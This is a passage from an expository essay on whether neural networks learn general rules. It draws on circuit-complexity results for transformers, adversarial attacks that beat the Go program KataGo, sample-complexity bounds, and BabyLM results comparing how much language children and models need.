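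Even a rule that contains variables can fail on a larger board if its numerical weight was trained on a smaller one. Russell's article discusses Markov logic networks, which attach such weights to first-order rules. Weights trained in one scenario do not transfer to scenarios with a different number of objects.

### Size and depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) give the standard definitions in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. A circuit consists of gates connected by wires, with no loops. A Boolean circuit has AND, OR and NOT gates. In a threshold circuit, each gate outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a fixed number of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A unit in a neural network is much like a threshold gate, except that its inputs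 have weights and its output can take values other than 0 and 1.

Parity is the usual example of how size and depth interact. The task is to decide whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A program can start with the answer "no", go through the bits and switch its answer at every 1. This takes a few lines of code and works for a row of any length. Circuits for a row of 30 bits vary enormously:

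| Circuit for the parity of 30 bits | Gates, leaving out NOT | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| One AND gate for every possible row with an odd number of 1s, then one OR gate | 536,870,913 | 2 |
| Small AND/OR circuits that combine bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on | 87 | 10 |
| Threshold gates for "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on up to 30, then one gate that adds and subtracts their outputs in turn | 31 | 2 |

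In the last design, a row with seven 1s switches on the first seven gates, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With eight 1s, the sum is 0.

In 1984 Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates compute parity at a fixed depth, the number of gates must grow faster than any fixed power of the row's length. For 30 bits, ten levels or a different kind of gate is enough to keep the circuit small. The units in neural networks resemble threshold gates, so networks can compute parity without being large. Whether circuits are a good language for a rule therefore depends on how deep they are and what their gates can do.

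The program still has one clear advantage, which is that it can handle rows of every length. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so doing the same with circuits takes a circuit family, with one circuit for each length. If the circuits in a family can be unrelated, the family can solve some problems that no program can, because the right answer for each length can be wired into its circuit. Nobody would know all the answers needed to build such a family, so complexity theorists usually study uniform families, where a single program with very little memory can produce the circuit for any length. What matters for Russell's argument is that the general rule is in the program that produces the circuits, since the circuit for 30 bits doesn't determine what the circuit for 31 should be.

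### Unrolling a program

Any program that runs for a limited time can be turned into a circuit by laying out its steps in order and giving each step its own gates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, cite a 1979 result by Pippenger and Fischer for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine that runs for T steps becomes a circuit of about T × log T gates, so a million steps would need about 20 million gates, up to a constant factor.

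*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) shows how to turn essentially any circuit into a neural network by replacing each gate with a small piece of network that does exactly the same job on a digital computer. The resulting network has about as many neurons as the circuit has gates, and roughly the same shape. For a Turing machine with a time limit, the method gives a network whose size grows roughly with the square of the running time. The theorem assumes unlimited perfect data and ideal training, so it is about what a network could hold, not what it would learn. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes a package that converts a description of a Turing machine into the weights of a network that simulates it, without any training.

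These results refute the claim that networks cannot compute what time-limited programs can, but they do not show that a circuit is as good a way to represent a rule as a program is. The rule for capture in Go is an example. A group is dead when none of its stones is next to an empty point. A program can find dead stones by marking every stone next to an empty point, then marking every stone that touches a marked stone of the same colour, and repeating this second step until nothing changes. The stones left unmarked are dead.

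On a board of 361 points, the marks need at most 360 rounds to spread, so the unrolled circuit has 360 rounds of 361 small updates, or about 130,000 updates. A shallower circuit can use the three-point rule instead. It begins with links between touching stones of the same colour, and in each round it links a to c if some b has links to both. The links reach about twice as far after each round, so nine rounds are enough. But each round covers all 47 million triples, which makes about 423 million steps, more than 3,000 times as many as in the deeper circuit.

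Neither circuit is impossibly large, but both repeat a step that the program states once. If nothing ties the 130,000 copies together, training has to get each one right from examples where that copy makes a difference. A copy in round 200 only matters on a board with an enormous winding group, and such boards almost never occur in real games. Training would therefore leave that copy more or less random, and nobody would notice until the strange position came up. (Superhuman Go programs have in fact lost games by misjudging unusual groups.)

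Weight sharing ties many of the copies together. A network that uses the same weights at every point has to learn each round's update only once, which reduces 130,000 copies to 360. Ordinary networks share weights across positions but not across layers, so a network that needs the same rule in its third and seventh layers has to learn it twice. Looped transformers avoid this by sending a signal through the same layers repeatedly. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) mentions work in which such networks execute sets of instructions.

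Russell's complaint that designers build in weight sharing by hand would apply equally to programming languages, whose designers built in loops. The fair test for both networks and systems that learn programs is whether they can use the loops they are given to form new general rules.

### One pass through a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. It divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. In every layer, an operation called attention gives each position an average of information from other positions, weighted toward those that match best. The same small network then processes each position separately.

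Merrill and Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. They assume that its numbers have logarithmic precision, meaning they gain only a fixed number of digits each time the text doubles in length. This is enough to store a position in the text, but not the whole text. Under this assumption, a uniform family of threshold circuits with constant depth and a moderate number of gates can do everything the transformer does. The class of problems such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

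In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain that the basic proof replaces each part of a layer with a shallow circuit. Attention takes averages, which requires gates that can count. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit stays shallow however long the text becomes.

A learner that explains an example from a domain theory has to chain together rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the chain may be as long as the theory. If a standard conjecture is true, the problem of working out what follows from a set of such rules and facts is outside TC⁰, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers could not follow chains of every length in a single pass. This limit would not prevent a transformer from finding the proof that the red box was safe, which took only a few steps.

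The same body of theory contradicts Russell's statement that a circuit cannot express "for every". Kolaitis and Sengupta report that TC⁰ exactly matches a version of first-order logic that has "for every", "there is", a quantifier for "most", and a way to read the binary digits of a position's number. A uniform family of shallow threshold circuits can therefore express any rule that this logic can. Li and colleagues showed that transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ in one pass if the lists of numbers at each position can grow with the text.

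To cover everything that a program can compute in polynomial time (a number of steps limited by some fixed power of the input's length), logicians have to add a way of repeating a rule until nothing changes. The program that marks stones in Go repeats a rule in this way. On this account, a single pass through a transformer can handle "for every point" but not "keep going until you have finished".

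This limit is real but easy to overstate. It depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which nobody had proved by August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, and a network that fails on sufficiently long inputs may still be right on every input that anyone gives it. Finally, it concerns exact answers in all cases, but a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time may be good enough.

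A Go board, for instance, has a fixed size. One transformer layer can do one round of the faster method for finding groups, if each point attends to all the points it is linked to and adds their links to its own. About a dozen layers would be enough for the full board, and large language models have many more than that.

The assumption about precision overstates what real models can do. They use a fixed number of digits however long the text is, and Li and colleagues proved that this restricts a single pass further, to AC⁰, the class for shallow circuits without counting gates. Such circuits cannot even determine whether most of a long row of bits are 1s. In practice this matters only when the text is long compared with what the digits can represent.

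Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that the limit might even help learning by narrowing the hypothesis space, although they had no evidence for this. They also designed a transformer that takes a description of a shallow circuit and some data as input, and correctly applies the circuit to the data. This is a serious problem for the view that knowledge is stored as thousands of copies in the weights, because a network can have one general ability to follow stated rules and receive the particular rule as text.

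### A circuit inside a loop

As Merrill and Sabharwal noted in their paper, their limit does not cover a model that uses chain of thought. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add:

| Steps written for an input of length n | For n = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
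| None | 0 | Problems within TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | About 1,000 | Also anything that a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking a game with a fixed number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of n | For example, 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, which moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer uses the text it has produced as its memory in place of a tape. For each step, it writes a token that records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find out what is on the tape at the machine's current position, it adds up all the moves so far to get the position, finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what it wrote.

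Li and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers with fixed precision, which can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. They also trained transformers on tasks that seem to require many steps in sequence. One was to combine a series of permutations, which is like following five cups while someone keeps swapping them. The transformers needed a very large number of layers or failed completely without written steps, but succeeded with them once the number of layers passed a small threshold. Parity is easier, and a single layer was enough to learn it. All these networks trained on large amounts of artificial data, so the experiments show that written steps make some rules learnable, but not that a network can learn them from a few examples.

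Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs use an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. Newer work needs less idealisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can imitate any Turing machine if the number of written steps is unlimited. But a million steps requires a million passes through a very large network, which Merrill and Sabharwal thought would probably be impractical.

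A model can get the same result with much less computation by writing a short program and running it on an ordinary computer, instead of carrying out each step itself. The computer can check all 47 million triples of points on a Go board in about a second.

An ordinary computer is also a circuit inside a loop. Its processor is a fixed arrangement of gates that works on the contents of a memory billions of times a second, and it can run any program because the program is in the memory. So a fixed circuit can use programs, and several projects have built such circuits into language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes how to place exact circuits in the weights of an already trained language model, and the LM² paper cites a project that put a whole processor inside Qwen3.5-4B. The designers calculated the weights directly, so these projects show that a language model has room for a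 processor, but not whether training would ever produce one.

If a reasoning model writes a correct general rule as a program, and can run it, it's hard to see why it matters that the rule was never in the weights. This seems to weaken one possible defence of Russell's doubts about reasoning models, which is that training shapes only the circuit and a program the model writes is just another output.

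*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports an experiment from November of that year in which leading language models wrote strategies for games, both as programs and directly as the weights of a small network. The models worked from a description of the game and its source code. For the networks, they seem to have designed a strategy out of rules and then translated it into weights, so that most units behaved as on/off switches. Every model's programs scored higher than its networks. As Russell says, programs appear to be the better language for stating a strategy, but deep networks wrote these programs, which raises a problem for another of his claims.

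### Whether training finds the short rule

People designed all the circuits described so far in this section, except those in the experiments by Li and colleagues. A designer who already knows the rule can build it into a network compactly. Training has to find the rule from examples, and it may instead find something that works only for similar examples.

Researchers test this with length generalisation, the ability to do a task on longer inputs than any in the training data. Suppose a network trains on adding numbers of up to 20 digits and then has to add 40-digit numbers. A network that learned the method taught in school could add the longer numbers, while one that learned tricks for particular lengths could not, although both might do equally well on the training examples.

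The results depend heavily on the task. A group led by Hattie Zhou proposed an explanation based on RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. As *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) summarises it, their conjecture is that a transformer can generalise to longer inputs if the task has a simple enough RASP program. Having a simple RASP program is different from having a small circuit. The 31-gate circuit for parity is very small, but it has a separate gate for each possible number of 1s. If a network learned this design from rows of up to 20 bits, nothing in its training would lead it to set the gate for "at least 25" correctly.

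Parity is awkward for training in another way. Gradient descent works by making small improvements, but a rule that uses 29 of the 30 bits is right only half the time on random rows, which is no better than guessing. Writing down the running answer after each bit makes the task much easier, because every step is then the same simple operation on two bits. Zhou's group found that changing the form of the task could greatly improve generalisation on both parity and addition.

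A network that can learn the general rule may not learn it every time it is trained. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), a different group, led by Yongchao Zhou, got transformers to add numbers two and a half times as long as those in training, but success varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. A person who has understood addition can add long numbers regardless of the order in which they did the exercises. This variation is good evidence for the most defensible form of Russell's claim, because the network could learn the general rule but whether it did depended partly on luck.

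More recently, researchers have looked inside the networks to see what they learned. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method by Huang and colleagues that rewrites a trained transformer as a RASP program, then experiments on it to find a small part that can do the task alone. The method recovered readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithms and artificial languages. At least in these cases, ordinary training produced a short general rule inside a circuit. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that circuits can only learn case by case, though it comes from small networks and tidy tasks, where a short program is most likely to exist.

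The design of the network also affects what training finds. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Zixuan Wang and colleagues that transformers can learn to select a few relevant tokens from a text, whereas fully connected networks, which have no weight sharing, cannot. Russell's criticism is therefore much stronger against the plain networks in textbooks than against the ones companies use. The choice of training examples may matter too. The subtitle of *Quantitative Generalization Bounds* is "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones", which fits the example of the winding group in Go, where a few boards with very long groups would do more to train the later rounds than thousands of ordinary boards.

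We still lack a way to make sure that training finds the general rule. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) argues that researchers have no control over which algorithms a network learns or how long it takes to learn them, and proposes a language for programming networks directly. Programming a network this way requires someone to know the algorithm already.

For tasks like parity and addition, the uncertainty has become less important in practice. A current language model can write a correct program for either task, and the program will work for a million digits as well as for 20. But nobody knows how to write a program for much of what people and networks do, such as judging whether a position in Go looks strong or whether a remark is sarcastic. A network's knowledge of how to do these things has to stay in its weights. If that knowledge is a large collection of special cases rather than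 a general rule, ordinary examples may never reveal this, and the only way to find out is to test the network on cases unlike those it trained on.

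## What the defeats of superhuman Go programs show

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. Yet researchers found a strategy that beats it almost every time, even though the same strategy loses to amateurs. The strategy exploits KataGo's errors about groups of stones, although a group can be defined exactly in a short program.

### Groups and eyes

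The empty points next to a group along the lines of the board are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. The definition of a group is recursive:

- A stone belongs to its own group.
- Any stone of the same colour next to a stone in the group also belongs to the group.

A program that applies the second line until it finds no new stones will find the whole group, whatever its shape.

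Players also need to judge whether a group is alive, meaning that the opponent can never capture it. This often depends on eyes, which are empty points that the group surrounds. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone played into either one would have no liberties. An eye is false if some of the stones around it are a separate piece that the opponent can cut off and capture. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator gives the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it.

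The rule of thumb fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring made of two arcs that meet only at two eyes. Both eyes look false, but each arc touches both of them, so the opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture either arc, which is impossible. The four points around one eye don't show this, because the other eye may be on the far side of the board.

"Group" can be defined exactly in two lines, but "alive" usually cannot. In the middle of a game, working out whether a group will live can require searching a huge number of possible moves. The attacks on KataGo test both concepts at once, so they are harder to interpret than they first appear.

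### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo combines a network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs the most promising moves and each player's chance of winning. The search tries those moves and the likely replies, and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. KataGo learned by playing against itself.

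Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search it could run KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the weights. A random network would lose every game to the full program, so training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to later versions, then to versions with more search.

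A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9 per cent of games. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained a new adversary.

This attack leads KataGo to build a large circular group around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the group from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 per cent. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

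| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits. More search helps it, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so nobody could rely on search as a defence. Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about a million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

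The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any of these games. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and used its strategy without computer help during play. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

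KataGo appears much stronger in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. But Shin had five hours for the deciding game, and KataGo was limited to 20 seconds a move. Shin also received a head start of two stones, whereas Pelrine gave KataGo a head start of nine.

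### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack in December 2022. They started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way, and later raised this share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated KataGo, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

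Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this repair and two others. One was nine rounds of attack and defence, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so KataGo might be expected to have trouble with a ring that spans half the board. A transformer can link any two points in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues built the first transformer-based Go program of professional strength and trained it only on its own games.

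| Repair | Original ring attack | New ring attack, with KataGo or its replacement at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | Defeated | Won 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Defeated | Won 42% |
| Transformer | Won 2.5% at 512 visits, with no training against it | Won 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, one new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. But each repair mostly protected against attacks the program had already faced. The new rings differed from the old ones in size or in the stones inside them. These differences have little effect on the right way to play, and people find all the versions easy to handle.

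Another adversary, using a weakness unrelated to rings, beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones. The natural reply is to take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. But the rule hardly ever matters in that shape, and the network seems not to have learned to apply it there. A person who knew the rule might also forget to check it, but would not need to learn it again for each shape.

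### KataGo since 2025

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because the developers have added many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, eyes, liberties and the groups they are fighting, and the network may still misjudge some untested combination.

Network design does matter to some extent. Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. On 24 games from the original adversary, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 70 per cent for a purely convolutional network and 24 per cent for the mixed one. KataGo gained transformer networks in the summer of 2026. In its announcement, *Transformers are here*, the game-analysis service AI Sensei reports stronger play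 and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. Given how Tseng's transformer fared, stronger play in general is weak evidence that the flaw has gone.

KataGo also has trouble with large boards. The rules of Go are the same on a board of any size, but KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which lists specially trained versions, notes that the official networks start to behave nonsensically on boards more than 30 lines wide. One volunteer spent months training a network that can handle them. However, a network trained only on boards of up to 15 by 15 played reasonably on 19 by 19. What these networks learn carries over to somewhat larger boards but not to much larger ones, as one would expect of a good approximation.

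### Whether KataGo learned what a group is

The defeats best support Russell's argument if KataGo never learned the two-line definition, only an approximation that works for the shapes in ordinary games. Wu suggested that convolutional networks may learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which fails on larger groups. Such a method could go wrong when the group forms a ring. If the network passed a count of liberties from stone to stone, the same liberties would arrive from both directions, and it might count them twice. A conventional program avoids this by marking the stones it has already visited.

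Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places at layer 26. Training against the attack changed the activity in those places in much the same way as opening the ring did. So the original network reacted to whether the ring was closed, and the error may lie in how it used that information. This is evidence against the claim that the network had no representation of rings at all, but it is weak because it comes from one pair of positions.

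A stronger objection is that the attacks exploit bad judgements about whether groups of stones will live, and no two-line program can supply good ones. KataGo's code already contains the exact rule for capture, and its search applies that rule whenever it tries out a move. This doesn't help if the capture is too far ahead for the search to reach and the network predicts with high confidence that it will never happen. A comment on *Beyond the board*, a post about the repairs, explains that some of the later attacks work by delaying the capture until it is too far off for the network to detect. KataGo is thus already a mixture of program and circuit, and adding an exact rule does little good unless the part that makes the judgements uses it.

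Another possible cause is the training games. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional layers as the sole cause and suspected self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore rings. The results of Ju and colleagues count against self-play as the whole explanation. Both of their full-board networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still easy to attack. Rings are rare in ordinary games, whether programs or people play them. But this explains only why the errors occur in rings. A learner that had the general rule would not need to see many rings, so the explanation fits Russell's view.

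People have blind spots too, and Wu says that the two-headed dragon fools many of them at first. The comparison with people is also unfair because the adversary had about a million games in which to find a weakness, against an opponent that could not learn between games. Nobody has searched for human weaknesses like that, and there may well be some. A better comparison is how people and KataGo learn once a weakness is known. Wu says that people usually understand the idea after an explanation or a few examples, while KataGo needed many ring positions and still failed on new variants. Part of the reason is that nobody can explain anything to KataGo, whose only inputs are the position and a few facts about the game. A language model can at least read the definition of a group, or write the program for it, so it may not share the flaw, though it might still fail to apply a rule it has just read.

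### An experiment to separate the explanations

The simplest experiment would test whether KataGo's network encodes exact facts about a position, rather than who is winning. Researchers could train a small read-out on the network's internal activity to predict whether two stones belong to the same group, how many liberties the group has, and whether it would survive even if its owner passed on every turn. Programs can compute all three answers. Researchers would train the read-out on ordinary shapes, then test it on rings and on long, winding groups that never close. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), a study of tactics in Go and a simpler board game, takes similar precautions by deriving its answers from the rules and including some test shapes that appear nowhere in the training data.

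| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Wrong about which stones belong together, in rings and long groups alike | The network has only a local approximation of a group |
| Wrong about this only in rings | The approximation handles distance but not loops |
| Right about groups and liberties, wrong about survival | The network has the idea of a group but misjudges life |
| Right about all three, though KataGo still loses | The information is there, but the network does not use it |

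Reading the information out correctly would not prove that KataGo's judgements depend on it, so researchers would also have to alter the part of the network's activity that carries it and see whether the judgements change. This is feasible. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traced Leela Zero's judgement of ladders (long zigzag chases across the board) to very few of the network's components.

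Researchers could test the effect of rarity by training copies of KataGo on increasing numbers of examples of one kind of ring and measuring how well each copy judges the other kinds. If a few dozen examples were enough for a copy to judge all the other kinds correctly, KataGo would have lacked only experience. The nine rounds of attack and defence suggest that it would take far more. Researchers could also give the same examples to beginners who have just learned the rules and to a language model with the rules in its prompt, then score all three learners on the same positions.

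## How many examples people and networks need

People needed far fewer examples than KataGo to understand the ring attack in Go. But the number of examples means little unless we also know how many possible rules the learner had ruled out before seeing any. Learning theory has a simple formula relating the two.

### What prior knowledge is worth

Suppose a learner has to find the rule that sorts things into "yes" and "no". The right rule is somewhere in its hypothesis space, and the learner adopts any rule that fits every example it has seen. If the examples are a random sample of the cases it will meet later, this many are enough:

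m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

- m is the number of examples.
- |H| is the number of rules in the hypothesis space, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- ε (epsilon) is the share of new cases that the learner may get wrong.
- δ (delta) is the acceptable risk that an unlucky sample leaves the learner with a worse rule than that.

The proof starts with a bad rule, one that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases. Such a rule fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

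Things with 20 yes-or-no attributes have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible descriptions. A learner that considers every way of sorting them has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 rules to choose from, so ln|H| is about 726,817. If ε and δ are both 0.05, we add ln 20, which is about 3, and multiply by 20 to get about 14.5 million examples.

Now suppose the learner knows that the rule is a simple conjunction, such as "has a long neck, has four legs and has no wings". Each attribute must be present, must be absent or does not matter, which leaves 3^20 possible rules. The natural logarithm of 3^20 is only about 22, which gives (22 + 3) × 20 = 500 examples.

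| What the learner knows beforehand | Rules left | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 14.5 million |
| The rule is a conjunction | 3.5 billion | 500 |
| It is a conjunction, and only three particular attributes can matter | 27 | 126 |
| The rule itself | 1 | 60 |

The last row gives 60 examples, although a learner that already has the right rule needs none, because the formula gives a number that is sufficient but may not be necessary. A learner that did not trust its rule would need 60 examples to check it, since a rule that was wrong more than 5 per cent of the time would pass 60 random tests less than 5 per cent of the time. An explanation-based learner skips this check. If its domain theory is true, the rule it derives is also true and needs no sample.

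The other numbers are also higher than necessary. If all the descriptions are equally common, about 3.1 million random examples would cover 95 per cent of them, and the learner could memorise the answers. Well-chosen examples help even more. A learner that knows the rule is a conjunction, and has one example that fits it, can find the exact rule with twenty questions by changing one attribute at a time and asking whether the result still fits. Parents and teachers also choose their examples, so a child may learn more from the one giraffe they are shown than from a random one.

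The formula is nearly useless for large networks. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, for which the formula gives about 220 billion examples. Yet networks often do well with fewer examples than they have weights. Gradient descent favours some of the rules that fit the examples over others, and this preference partly substitutes for prior knowledge. Nobody can yet calculate how much it reduces the number of examples a large network needs, so researchers have to measure it.

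### Words heard and words read

People and networks are easiest to compare on language, because both learn from words. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained its 2023 language model, Llama 2, on 2 trillion tokens, and in 2025 Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so Qwen3 was trained on at least 300,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard.

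This makes it possible to check Russell's claims about billions of examples. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020, he said that deep learning researchers seemed to expect networks to learn harder things, such as writing an email to ask for a job, from "billions or trillions of examples". In the 2026 interview that Stellar Moments describes, he said that networks need four or five billion examples where a person needs four or five.

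If every token the network has to predict counts as an example, Russell's trillions are right and his four or five billion is thousands of times too low. But if an example means a job application, the claim is wrong, because current chatbots write application emails on request and no developer collected a billion job applications. The same pretraining also taught them to translate, summarise and program, so it makes little sense to count all of it as examples needed to learn any one of these tasks.

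The ratio of 300,000 has a similar flaw, because Qwen3 and a 12-year-old have learned different things. Qwen3 handles over a hundred languages and was trained on text about law and chemistry, which few 12-year-olds have read. A fairer comparison would be how much text each needs to learn the same skill.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest held since 2023, makes this comparison for English grammar and some other language skills. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

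In the first contest, ELC-BERT, the best model trained on 100 million words, scored 0.74 overall, ahead of Llama 2's 0.71, with less than a ten-thousandth of the text. These figures make the gap with children look smaller than it is, because ELC-BERT went through its data more than 450 times and so processed some 44 billion words. Its developers also fine-tuned it for each of the language-understanding tasks, whereas Llama 2 had to pick these up from its prompt and still did better on them.

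ELC-BERT's overall lead came from a test of how models generalise. A model first trains on sentences for which two rules give the same answers. For example, "The big dog barked" is labelled "yes" and "A dog barked" is labelled "no", which fits both the superficial rule "contains the word *the*" and the grammatical rule "contains an adjective". New sentences such as "A big dog barked" then show which rule the model learned. A score of 1 means that it always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always followed the superficial one. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26, so even after training on trillions of tokens, Llama 2 had only a weak tendency to follow the grammatical rule.

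Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compare models from several years of this research in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. They report that most other entries preferred the superficial rule. On BLiMP, the best model scores 0.81 after training on 10 million words and only 0.86 after 100 million, while individual people score about 0.9. Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of tokens, scored 0.84, which suggests that BLiMP hardly measures what the extra text adds.

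The small models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The boy who is crying is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner might instead move the first one and produce "Is the boy who crying is hungry?" Simple questions such as "Is the boy hungry?" don't show which "is" to move, because they contain only one. Children still learn the right rule, but Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words do barely better than chance at forming questions. These were mostly small models of an old design, so a better design might do better.

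Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from using speech to children as training text. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of this speech scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They conclude that networks and children probably learn language in different ways, though they don't take this as proof that children are born with a grammar.

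The organisers now limit entries to about ten passes through the data, since no child hears every sentence hundreds of times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in the 100-million-word track of the 2025 contest beat the previous year's winning method under this limit. The limit still applies in the 2026 contest, and Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4*, added a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese.

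Developers have a practical reason to care how many examples a network needs. The computing power they use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, but the text on the web grows by only about 3 per cent. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. Those tokens amount to about 150 million words, not far above a child's total.

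With the usual settings, more passes over the training text or a larger network helped at first, but then the models began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. Using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, fixed this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped further, perhaps because each network learns different useful features.

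Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match this combination's best possible result. The estimate assumes an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, but some of the gain is achievable in practice. They trained one network to imitate a group of eight and kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage. In further training on mathematical text, 4 billion tokens used in this way gave better results than 73 billion used in the ordinary way. A fivefold reduction is useful to a company that is running out of text, but it is tiny compared with the difference between trillions of tokens and the amount of speech a child hears while growing up.

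### When people learn from one example

Bower said that people usually need only one example. Ahn, Mooney and colleagues (1987) tested this in *Schema Acquisition from One Example*. Their model of how people generalise was the program that had learned about ransom from the story of John and Mary.

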